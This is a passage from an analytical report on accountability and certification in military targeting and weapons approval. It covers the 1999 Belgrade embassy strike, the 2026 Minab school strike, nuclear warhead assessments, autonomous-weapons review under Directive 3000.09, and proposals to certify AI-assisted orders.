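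The statute also raised the maximum sentence for knowingly making a false declaration to the court from five years to ten, and requires at least suspension without pay for officials who commit intentional misconduct before the court. These penalties would cover someone like Clinesmith, but not an agent who honestly overlooked a fact or a senior official who approved the application without knowing that fact.

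The disputes of 2026 have mostly concerned Section 702, a different part of FISA that lets the government monitor foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. In September, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government had missed a legal deadline for releasing a surveillance court ruling. A month later, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argued that the government was hiding its own misuse of Section 702. The 2024 statute ordered a new inspector general's report, but it covers how the FBI searches Section 702 data and will not show whether applications like those against Page now include the facts that help the target.

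## The 1999 Belgrade embassy strike: a target that passed every check

Officers who approve a bombing target work from a folder that other people have prepared, much as Rosenstein worked from a prepared application. On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 embassy staff. The target folder had identified the building as the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency.

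*Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) is the US government's explanation to China, which Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, presented in Beijing that June. *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (1999) is the testimony that George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave to the House intelligence committee in July. *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) is the testimony that John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, gave on the same day. The three accounts largely agree, but all three come from officials of the government that dropped the bombs.

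### How the CIA located the building

The CIA had the agency's correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer tried to work them out from three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997. None of them showed the agency, so the officer estimated its position from house numbers:

1. The officer marked two hotels and a party headquarters whose addresses were known. They stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
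2. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings across to Bulevar Umetnosti.
3. The officer assumed that where a line crossed Bulevar Umetnosti, the house number was the same as at the other end.

This works only if parallel streets use the same numbers in the same order, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. In this part of Belgrade they did not, and the officer chose a building about 300 metres from the real headquarters. Soldiers use the technique to find an approximate position in the field, but Tenet said nobody should use it to aim bombs.

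The officer had no evidence of how Bulevar Umetnosti was numbered, and someone who had lived in Belgrade might have noticed the mistake at once. Some CIA employees knew where the Chinese embassy was, but they were not consulted because nobody was looking for an embassy.

Nominating targets was also unfamiliar work for the CIA, which normally advised the military on what kinds of target mattered. This was the only target of the war that it nominated itself, according to The Independent, and it had no written procedure for doing so. The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings, but nobody at them explained or questioned how the officer had found the building, so the package went to the military without any warning that the location was an estimate.

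### What the reviewers checked

The military received the nomination in late April. Each group of reviewers had a chance to catch the mistake:

| Who | What they considered | What could have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CIA meetings | The nomination as a whole | Asking how the officer had found the building |
| US European Command | The target's military value, protected sites nearby, and whether its coordinates matched the database | Asking someone who knew Belgrade |
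| Joint Staff at the Pentagon | Much the same material | Sending the package to other intelligence agencies, as the usual process required |
| Senior approvers | Whether the target was legitimate and how to limit other damage | A note on the method of location, which the folder lacked |
| Bomber crew | How to carry out the order | Nothing they could see at night from that height |

European Command's check of the coordinates was circular. Its staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered in the database. A match showed only that the two records agreed, not that the arms agency was in the building.

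Reviewers also compared the target with a "no-hit list" of buildings that American forces should not attack, such as embassies, hospitals and schools. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every military and intelligence database that included it still had the old address, about four miles away. Pickering acknowledged that the government had not built the target databases and the no-hit list independently, so the outdated address had spread from one to another. Like the retail chain's revenue checks, which all relied on one faulty table of delivery dates, these checks together offered little more protection than a single check.

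Satellite pictures were a separate source, but they showed an ordinary office building with no visible flag or seal.

A correct no-hit list would have saved the embassy, but it would not have protected a block of flats if the officer's lines had led there, because the list covers only specially protected places. None of the reviewers checked the location itself, which is the only general protection against bombing the wrong building.

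Hamre said that senior officers normally assume the location is right when they approve a target. He thought they would have questioned this one if the folder had described how the location was found. His view is plausible, though easy to hold in hindsight, because a note that someone had estimated the position from house numbers a mile away would have raised questions. Neither he nor Tenet named the person who gave final approval. Hamre said that the regional commander generally approved targets first, and that those needing a decision by the president or the defence secretary then went through the Joint Staff.

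He also argued that the system had worked for 99.9 percent of targets, because this was the only one of about 900 that target developers had located in the wrong building. That figure may be too high, because NATO might never have found out if it had bombed the wrong warehouse, while a strike on an embassy is quickly known.

### The officer who doubted the location

One intelligence officer did suspect a mistake. Targeting was not part of his job, but he had heard about the nomination by chance and remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the arms agency a block away.

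On May 4 he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. He did not yet know that the building was on the list of bombing targets.

When he returned on the afternoon of May 7, he found out that the strike was planned for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before, and another officer in Naples told him that the bomber was already on its way. The two sides remembered the conversation differently. According to Tenet, the people in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the arms agency, which would have made it a legitimate target. He never suspected that the building was an embassy.

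The intelligence officer's doubt failed to stop the strike partly because he raised it with colleagues who could not cancel it, and it never reached the senior managers who might have. When the auditor David Bukzin warned Cedric Kushner Promotions not to file its report, he at least reached the finance chief who was about to file it. The intelligence officer had to find out for himself who was handling the target and how soon they would attack it. Neither Tenet nor Pickering mentioned any requirement to ask before take-off whether anyone still had doubts.

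### Why China rejected the explanation

According to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*, Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told Pickering that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake. Chinese officials thought the United States must have known where the embassy was. Their disbelief was reasonable, because American diplomats had visited the new building, its address was in the phone book, and the only target the CIA nominated in the war turned out to be the embassy.

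In October 1999 two newspapers, The Observer in London and Politiken in Copenhagen, reported that NATO had attacked the embassy on purpose because the embassy was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. They relied on unnamed military and intelligence sources, and the American and British governments denied the story. The New York Times also investigated and reported in April 2000 that it had found no evidence of a deliberate attack, although it blamed a wider group of people than the American government had.

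Pickering argued that the United States needed China's support at the United Nations to end the war, and that some of the database errors dated back to 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the strike. A plotter could have exploited an old error, which weakens the second argument. But a mistake is still more likely than a plot, which would not easily explain why the CIA gave Congress such an embarrassing account of its own incompetence, including the fact that an officer had tried to warn people.

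The review process looks no better if the newspapers were right that the strike was deliberate. Someone who wanted to bomb the embassy could have got it past the reviewers just by labeling it as an arms agency.

### Sanctions after mistaken strikes

Tenet told Congress that he was ultimately responsible for the intelligence failure. Hamre said the bombing was ultimately the Defense Department's error, because a department crew had carried out a department order.

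In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one employee and punished six others. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reports that the six, who included a senior official and four managers, received punishments ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand. According to Swan (2000) of Voice of America, the dismissed employee was mid-level, and the other six could not receive raises or promotions for a year. All seven worked for the CIA, which had nominated the target but had no power to approve it. Tenet praised the officer who had raised doubts.

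Like the officials who signed the Carter Page applications, the senior approvers had the excuse that nobody had given them the facts that mattered. But they had also made a practice of not asking how analysts had located a target, and punishing only the people below them gave their successors little reason to start asking.

The military has sometimes punished its own people for mistaken strikes. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but none faced criminal charges. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon punished nobody. No military rule resembles Section 304, under which an executive can lose a year's bonus for somebody else's misconduct.

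Hamre was more interested in fixing the process. He suggested that target folders describe how analysts had located the target, with stricter standards for city offices than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise from the air. Tenet wanted folders to state how confident analysts were and what evidence they had. The government also promised to record embassy moves and keep its databases current, although Tenet admitted that it could not do so for every city in the world.

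### How American forces approve targets now

American forces choose many of their targets long before a war. For these "deliberate" targets, the process has several layers:

- *Target development.* Specialised analysts identify a building and enter it in a database, often years in advance. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* quotes a former senior defence official who said that nobody may review the entry again until commanders consider a strike.
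- *Vetting.* Intelligence staff assess whether the information about the target is accurate. If it is old, they are supposed to check it against newer satellite images.
- *Validation.* The commander's staff ask whether an attack would serve the military's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise them.
- *Collateral damage estimate.* Planners estimate the harm that a particular weapon would do to civilians and protected buildings nearby, and look for ways to reduce it.
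- *Approval.* A commander with authority over that kind of target decides. If the expected harm to civilians exceeds a set limit, the decision goes to someone more senior.

People also recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

A misidentified target weakens the later checks. If the database lists a school as a barracks, planners will estimate the harm to the buildings around it but not to the children inside. The estimate will be too low, so a more junior commander may be able to approve the attack.

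The laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The Ninth Circuit similarly requires a corporate officer to have a sufficient basis for a certificate. But what is feasible depends on the time and information available, and the duty to verify does not by itself require a named person to sign a statement of what they verified.

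### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13.

In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues report that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible for a missile strike on a school in Iran. The building had once belonged to the Iranian naval base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled it a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used this outdated information to set the missiles' coordinates.

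The Belgrade embassy had looked like any other office building from above, but the school had changed visibly. A fence separating it from the base was built between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed new public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and noted them in a program that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. As in Belgrade, someone in the government had the right information, but it never reached the records that the reviewers used.

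Senior commanders may have had less excuse than their predecessors in 1999, whose folder included no warning. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases contained warnings that information on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. According to his unnamed sources, commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war. If so, their conduct might meet the definition of recklessness that courts apply to executives. But a warning that many entries are old is less alarming than a warning that one of them is a school, and exactly what the commanders saw is not public.

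The role of AI in the strike on the Iranian school is in dispute. American forces used Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, and Anthropic's language model Claude. In March, Barnes and colleagues reported that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. Officials told them that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review were citing too much reliance on AI, along with old satellite images and staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

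The two accounts may be compatible. Analysts had classified the building as military long before anyone used Claude, so the original error was human. But AI may have made that error less likely to be caught if it let officers process more targets without giving them more time to check each one. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, although in practice several people share the work and do much of it in advance. Even at the rate Hamre counted in 1999, one location error per 900 targets, the forces would have attacked about 14 wrong places in that month.

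The officer leading the independent inquiry sent an initial report to Central Command in April. By early July the Pentagon had still not asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike, according to Cohen. One official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review, while another source said both could have happened at the same time. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would not release the inquiry's findings until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By then, Congress had been asking for them for months.

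## Vouching for a weapon before it is used: nuclear warheads and autonomous systems

The bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade worked as designed and flew to the coordinates in the target folder. The officers who approved the strike had little reason to doubt that they would, because engineers had already tested that type of bomb. A system attestation is a statement that tests have shown a system to work within stated limits. A chief executive makes a similar statement when she vouches for her company's controls.

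The US government requires system attestations for nuclear warheads and autonomous weapons, both of which are hard to test before use. It no longer tests warheads by detonating them, and it cannot know before a war what an autonomous weapon will encounter on the battlefield.

### The yearly letters on nuclear warheads

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992, after more than a thousand earlier tests. Most of its warheads are now decades old. In 1995 President Clinton asked for a yearly judgment on whether the warheads still worked without testing, and Congress required it by law in 2002. The law moved to a new place in the US Code in December 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* reproduces the current text.

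Four officials report each year. Three are the heads of the nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia, which is responsible for most of the other parts. The fourth is the commander of Strategic Command, whose forces would use the weapons. By December 1 each of them has to state in writing:

- how safe, reliable and effective each type of warhead under his or her responsibility is;
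- whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem, and if so, which test and why nothing else would do;
- which other tests might be useful, and how ready the country is to conduct them;
- anything that makes it harder for the official to judge these matters accurately.

The Section 302 certificate has no equivalent of the last item, which requires laboratory directors to write down any doubts about their own ability to evaluate a weapon. A chief executive with similar doubts about evaluating a control can't add them to the certificate, because the SEC fixed its wording.

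The reports go to the secretaries of defense and energy, who can add comments but must pass the reports to the President "without change" by February 1. The President then has until March 15 to forward the reports and comments to Congress. If he does not, the four officials must brief the congressional defence committees themselves. The intelligence officer who doubted the location of the Belgrade target had no similar way to bring those doubts to the most senior officials.

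Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the law also sets no special penalty for a careless or mistaken assessment, although lying to the government is a crime under general criminal law. The reports are classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with what later comes to light, as researchers did with companies' control reports.

### What the directors rely on

A laboratory director cannot inspect every warhead, just as a chief executive cannot inspect every sale. Engineers traditionally took 11 warheads of each type out of the stockpile every year, dismantled them and tested the parts. Examining 22 warheads over two years gave them about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.9²²) of finding a defect that affected 10 percent of warheads, but only about a 20 percent chance of finding one that affected 1 percent.

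Engineers also fly missiles and drop bombs with mock nuclear parts. In other experiments, they set off a warhead's conventional explosives around a substitute for plutonium and photograph the result with powerful X-rays. Some underground experiments use real plutonium, but in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Scientists use computer models to predict a full explosion from these partial tests, and they check the models against measurements from the old nuclear tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes its archive of such data as the basis of its yearly assessment. The warheads in those tests were new, so the measurements give less direct evidence about how old parts behave.

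The laboratories summarise much of this evidence by comparing a warhead's margin with the uncertainty about it:

ratio = (expected performance − minimum needed) ÷ uncertainty

In a modern warhead, a first nuclear explosion sets off a second, larger one. Suppose the first must release at least 6 kilotons of energy to do this, and the models predict 9. (These figures are invented, since the real ones are secret.) The margin is 3 kilotons. The prediction could be wrong by 1.2 kilotons and the minimum by 0.9. If the two errors are independent, scientists can combine them by taking the square root of 1.2² + 0.9², which gives a total uncertainty of 1.5 kilotons. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2.

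If ageing lowers the predicted energy to 7.8 kilotons, the margin falls to 1.8 and the ratio to 1.2, which still leaves a little to spare. But a single flaw in the computer model might cause both errors, making the explosion look stronger and the minimum look lower than it really is. The errors then add up to 2.1, the ratio is about 0.86, and the warhead may fail. The result therefore depends on whether the errors share a source, as it did with the retail chain's three checks on revenue. The ratio also leaves out any problem nobody has thought of.

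Each laboratory must set up a red team, including experts from both of the other laboratories, to review and challenge the director's assessment. The team gives its findings to the director, who must summarise and discuss them in the report. The law also allows, but does not require, dual validation teams of weapons experts from the laboratory that is not in charge of the warhead. These teams see all the test data and run their own calculations and experiments. They resemble an outside auditor more than the red teams do because they can produce their own evidence, although they still depend on the same past nuclear tests.

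### Whether a director can report bad news

Private contractors run the three laboratories for the Energy Department, which grades their work and pays them accordingly. A director who wrote that a warhead needed a nuclear test would be admitting that the laboratory's costly substitutes for testing had failed, and would also set off a diplomatic crisis. Critics who want to resume testing have long suspected that these pressures make directors too reassuring. Some opponents of testing worry instead that the laboratories have a financial interest in finding problems, because problems justify new facilities and warheads.

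Another statute is meant to protect directors by forbidding anyone, including the President's representatives, to punish or constrain them for giving a professional opinion on the stockpile. It can't remove the subtler pressures on a director whose employer wants to keep a contract. The pressure can also change direction. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said days later that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions.

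As far as the public knows, the assessments have never called for a nuclear test. The warheads may be in good condition, or directors may be reluctant to say otherwise, and outsiders cannot tell which. The same problem arises with sub-certifications, which rarely turn up a concern. Directors do report less serious problems, since the law requires them to summarise every significant investigation of a possible defect. The red teams also discourage directors from ignoring a defect, because experts at two other laboratories may have seen it.

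### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Approval of autonomous weapons rests on a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is its most recent full revision before 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Senior officials have to approve such a weapon twice:

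| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment"; the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or stop or ask an operator; the design takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
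| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; the vice chairman | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action; trained operators can understand it and switch it off; someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use; engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly; the legal review is complete |

Like the Section 302 certificate, most of these findings concern a process, and nobody has to promise that the weapon will never attack the wrong target. The directive's goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. This is close to the reasonable assurance that companies' controls must give, and neither standard sets a numerical threshold. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the directive does not require a personal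 certificate or set a penalty for approving a weapon without a sufficient basis.

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people;
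- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons or mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not bind the CIA either, although the CIA has used armed drones.

When there is an urgent military need, any of the officials who approve weapons can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. A chief executive can't get permission to skip a quarter's certificate because the company is busy. The Pentagon would most want a waiver during a war, when it would also have the least time for testing.

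The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the most important, because it depends on how the military means to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. The company says they can find and track targets and coordinate with one another, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. A change in operating rules could make such a drone an autonomous weapon without any change to the hardware. Commanders would need approval for that, but it could be hard to determine whether a particular use required it. If a brigade sends drones after a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether a drone that hunts for them one by one is still attacking the group the operator selected.

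The review does not cover software that helps people choose targets, whether that software counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon or as no weapon at all. American forces would therefore not have needed these officials' approval for the systems they used to process targets in Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

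### Whether the review has been used

By 2022, ten years after the first version of the directive, no part of the department had triggered the full review. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official (not the former inspector general of the same name), confirmed this, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or developers had designed and described their weapons to avoid it. The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to advise developers, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Congress has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons, but voters and allies still cannot easily find out which ones passed.

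In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the 2023 rules may not last. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz (the former Pentagon official) note that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. That arrangement has no equivalent of a company's independent auditor.

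A Senate committee has tried to make the review harder to abandon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft defence bill would write the review into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and require weapons to record how they selected targets. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

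The military is also in a hurry. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that a new command for uncrewed weapons is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. If the military buys many more types of autonomous weapon, three senior officials will have to judge more of them and will rely more on other people's summaries.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, and that this operator is responsible for lawful use. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which sets out how to approve weapons that need no further intervention after activation. The second, taken alone, would put the blame on the person with the least influence over how well a weapon was designed and tested. Sarbanes-Oxley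 instead moved responsibility towards top executives.

### What testing can show about a weapon that learns

Testers can fire an autonomous weapon as often as their budget allows, an advantage the nuclear laboratories don't have. As with the retail chain's sample of 300 bills, a perfect record only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a drone never chooses a wrong target in 3,000 mock attacks, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

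This holds only if real attacks resemble the mock ones. Suppose the tests included no snow, a tenth of the real attacks take place in snow, and the drone errs in 5 percent of those. Even if it makes no errors in other conditions, its overall error rate is 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. Another 3,000 tests without snow would not reveal the problem. An enemy will also look for conditions that confuse the drone and try to create them. The people who assess warheads have to account for aging, but not for an opponent trying to mislead them in this way.

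Software updates create a further problem because the earlier tests covered only the earlier version. The directive requires tests after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work, with simulation where feasible. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. A series of updates, none of them substantial, could therefore produce a weapon that behaves very differently from the one the officials approved.

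Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes how fast this can happen. During a flight of about three hours in April 2026, control of a test aircraft passed back and forth among programs from three companies. Legal reviewers are used to weapons whose software stays much the same once in service. They also have trouble with algorithms whose reasoning they can't follow and with commercial code that companies keep secret. The June 2026 memorandum addresses part of the problem by directing agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The retail chain's finance chief, whose supplier updated the model on March 20, had no such protection.

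One partial solution is a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the weapon's behavior while it operates. If the weapon leaves its approved area or behaves in a way that testers never checked, the monitor can switch it to a safe mode or hand control to a person. Engineers can test a simple monitor much more thoroughly than a learning system. But a monitor that enforces a boundary cannot distinguish a barracks from a school inside it. If the monitor and the weapon get their position from the same satellite signal, jamming may cause position errors in both.

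An honest system attestation for a learning weapon would therefore have to state the software version, the test conditions and the number of failures, and it would expire when any of these changed. An official who approves a weapon "for use against armoured vehicles" promises much more than the tests can support. The directive requires continued monitoring, which is a step towards the narrower kind of attestation.

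### Contractors' yearly affirmations

American defence's closest copy of the corporate certificate covers computer security. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which the Pentagon began writing into contracts in November 2025, companies that handle sensitive information must meet security requirements. Most companies with sensitive technical data must meet 110, such as controlling who can log in and recording what users do. Some companies assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor every three years.

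A senior company official, the "affirming official", must declare after each assessment, and every year in between, that the company meets the requirements and will continue to meet them. Like a chief executive under Section 302, the affirming official vouches for a system of controls that other people run. The promise of future compliance goes further than anything in the corporate certificate.

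A false affirmation can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove that anyone knew the affirmation was false, whereas prosecutors must prove knowledge under Section 906. Employees who report a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. This gives people who know about a defect a reason to report it, whereas corporate sub-certification seemed to make some employees less willing to report problems.

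In 2021, before the affirmations began, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP told the Pentagon that it scored 104 on a security scale that runs from minus 203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. The company corrected its report only in June 2023, three months after the government had sent it a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's suit. The consultant's score was valuable evidence because it showed when the company learned its reported score was wrong. Companies usually pay in such cases, as MORSECORP did, so an official who signs an affirmation has less to lose personally than an executive who certifies false accounts.

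Congress has started to extend this model to AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI systems it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering with training data. The Pentagon must build these rules into its purchasing regulations and the certification programme. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that a first progress report to Congress was due in mid-June 2026 and argues that what matters is what the rules will do.

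Even good rules of this kind would cover only part of the risk. A supplier could truthfully affirm that nobody had stolen or tampered with its model even if the model regularly misidentified schools as barracks. Security is easier to certify than target selection because assessors can check security against a list of requirements, and no one has yet written such a list for choosing targets.

### Cummings's case for certifying the weapon

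Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, would make certification the main safeguard. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that "meaningful human control" over each attack, which campaigners against autonomous weapons usually demand, has no agreed meaning, and that such control is often an illusion. A person who launches a missile from 4,000 miles away has little control over what happens at the target. Someone watching the missile's camera in its last seconds needs about half a second just to react, and has to decide under stress with too much information.

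Her main example is an accident over northern Iraq in 1994. Two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Humans were in control throughout, and one investigation found 130 human errors.

Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Engineers would then prove through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. Manufacturers and the armed forces would both certify this against international standards, which do not exist yet. She thought cruise missiles already met the test for fixed, well-mapped buildings, but that weapons using machine learning to find moving targets did not, because their vision systems could fail to recognise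 a school bus on its side. For moving targets, she wanted people to stay in control until the technology improved.

The technology has advanced since 2019, when no offensive autonomous weapons were in use on changing battlefields. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, deployed in February 2025, that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. But using a weapon does not prove that it meets her standard, and the testing difficulty she described remains.

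Her doubts about control have also gained support. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An officer who has 86 seconds for each target can give only nominal approval.

One weakness of her proposal, however, is that "better than a human" is hard to prove. By Hamre's count, American target developers put about one target in 900 in the wrong building in 1999. To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine does better at that task, testers would need about 2,700 trials without a mistake. The human error rate is also uncertain because it rests on a single known error.

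An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose pilots misidentify 10 targets in 1,000 and a certified weapon misidentifies only 5. If the weapon's 5 mistakes all come from confusing one model of ambulance with a missile launcher, every copy of the weapon will probably make the same mistake until someone finds and corrects it. Pilots can share an error too, as the two over Iraq did, but an error is less likely to be common to all pilots than to all weapons running the same software.

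Lawyers raise a different objection, that the law of war imposes duties that depend on what is happening at the time of an attack, which no certificate issued months earlier can describe. An attacker must call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military, and must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Cummings expected that future weapons might be able to detect a child and divert themselves. Until they can, certifying the weapon does not replace the duty to check the attack. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, whereas Cummings doubted that a ban would stop those most likely to abuse such weapons.

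The most serious problem is in Cummings's first level. She acknowledged that people make mistakes there, as in Belgrade, but wrote that "the line of accountability is quite clear". Accountability for the Belgrade strike was not clear, since the government punished only CIA employees, who had no power to approve it. In Belgrade and later in Minab, people chose the wrong target and precise weapons hit it, so better certification of the weapons would have saved nobody.

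Her proposal to end manufacturers' protection from lawsuits would fill a gap, but the protection is less complete than she suggested. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, a manufacturer can generally avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The last condition gives manufacturers a reason to disclose dangers. The first condition may be hard to meet for a weapon that learns, because nobody can precisely specify behaviour that the weapon will learn from data.

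## Could officials certify orders that AI carries out?

Suppose a commander wants to send armed drones into a valley for six hours to find and destroy mobile missile launchers. The enemy jams radio links there, so the drones will have to choose their targets without her. She might still sign a statement about how she and her staff prepared the order. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes that companies that develop AI take on duties modelled on the Act. Officials who order attacks work under conditions that no company faces, so a certificate written for executives may not suit them.

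### What the corporate certificate depends on

The Section 302 certificate relies on seven features of corporate reporting. Military orders share only some of them:

| Feature of corporate reporting | Orders that AI carries out | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| The process repeats every quarter | One system may attack thousands of times, but each order has its own place, purpose and enemy | Largely for the system, less for the order |
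| Records last for years | Software can log what it detected and did, unless the drone is lost | Yes, if someone must keep the logs |
| Outside auditors examine the controls | Testers and inspectors work for the same government, and suppliers keep their code secret | Partly |
| Errors below a threshold do not matter | A limit on a system's error rate is possible, but no wrongful death is too small to count | Only for the system |
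| Signers have weeks to prepare | Staff may have months for a fixed target and seconds for a moving one | Depends on the target |
| The company can restate its accounts | Nobody can reverse a strike | No |
| A regulator can punish a false certificate | The armed forces mostly investigate themselves | Weakly |

Record-keeping is the easiest feature of Sarbanes-Oxley to copy. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes a continuous archive of what a system did, how it reached its decisions and what its operators told it. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, warns against confusing such traceability with accountability, which requires someone to answer for the result. Someone with the power to act on the evidence in these records still has to read them.

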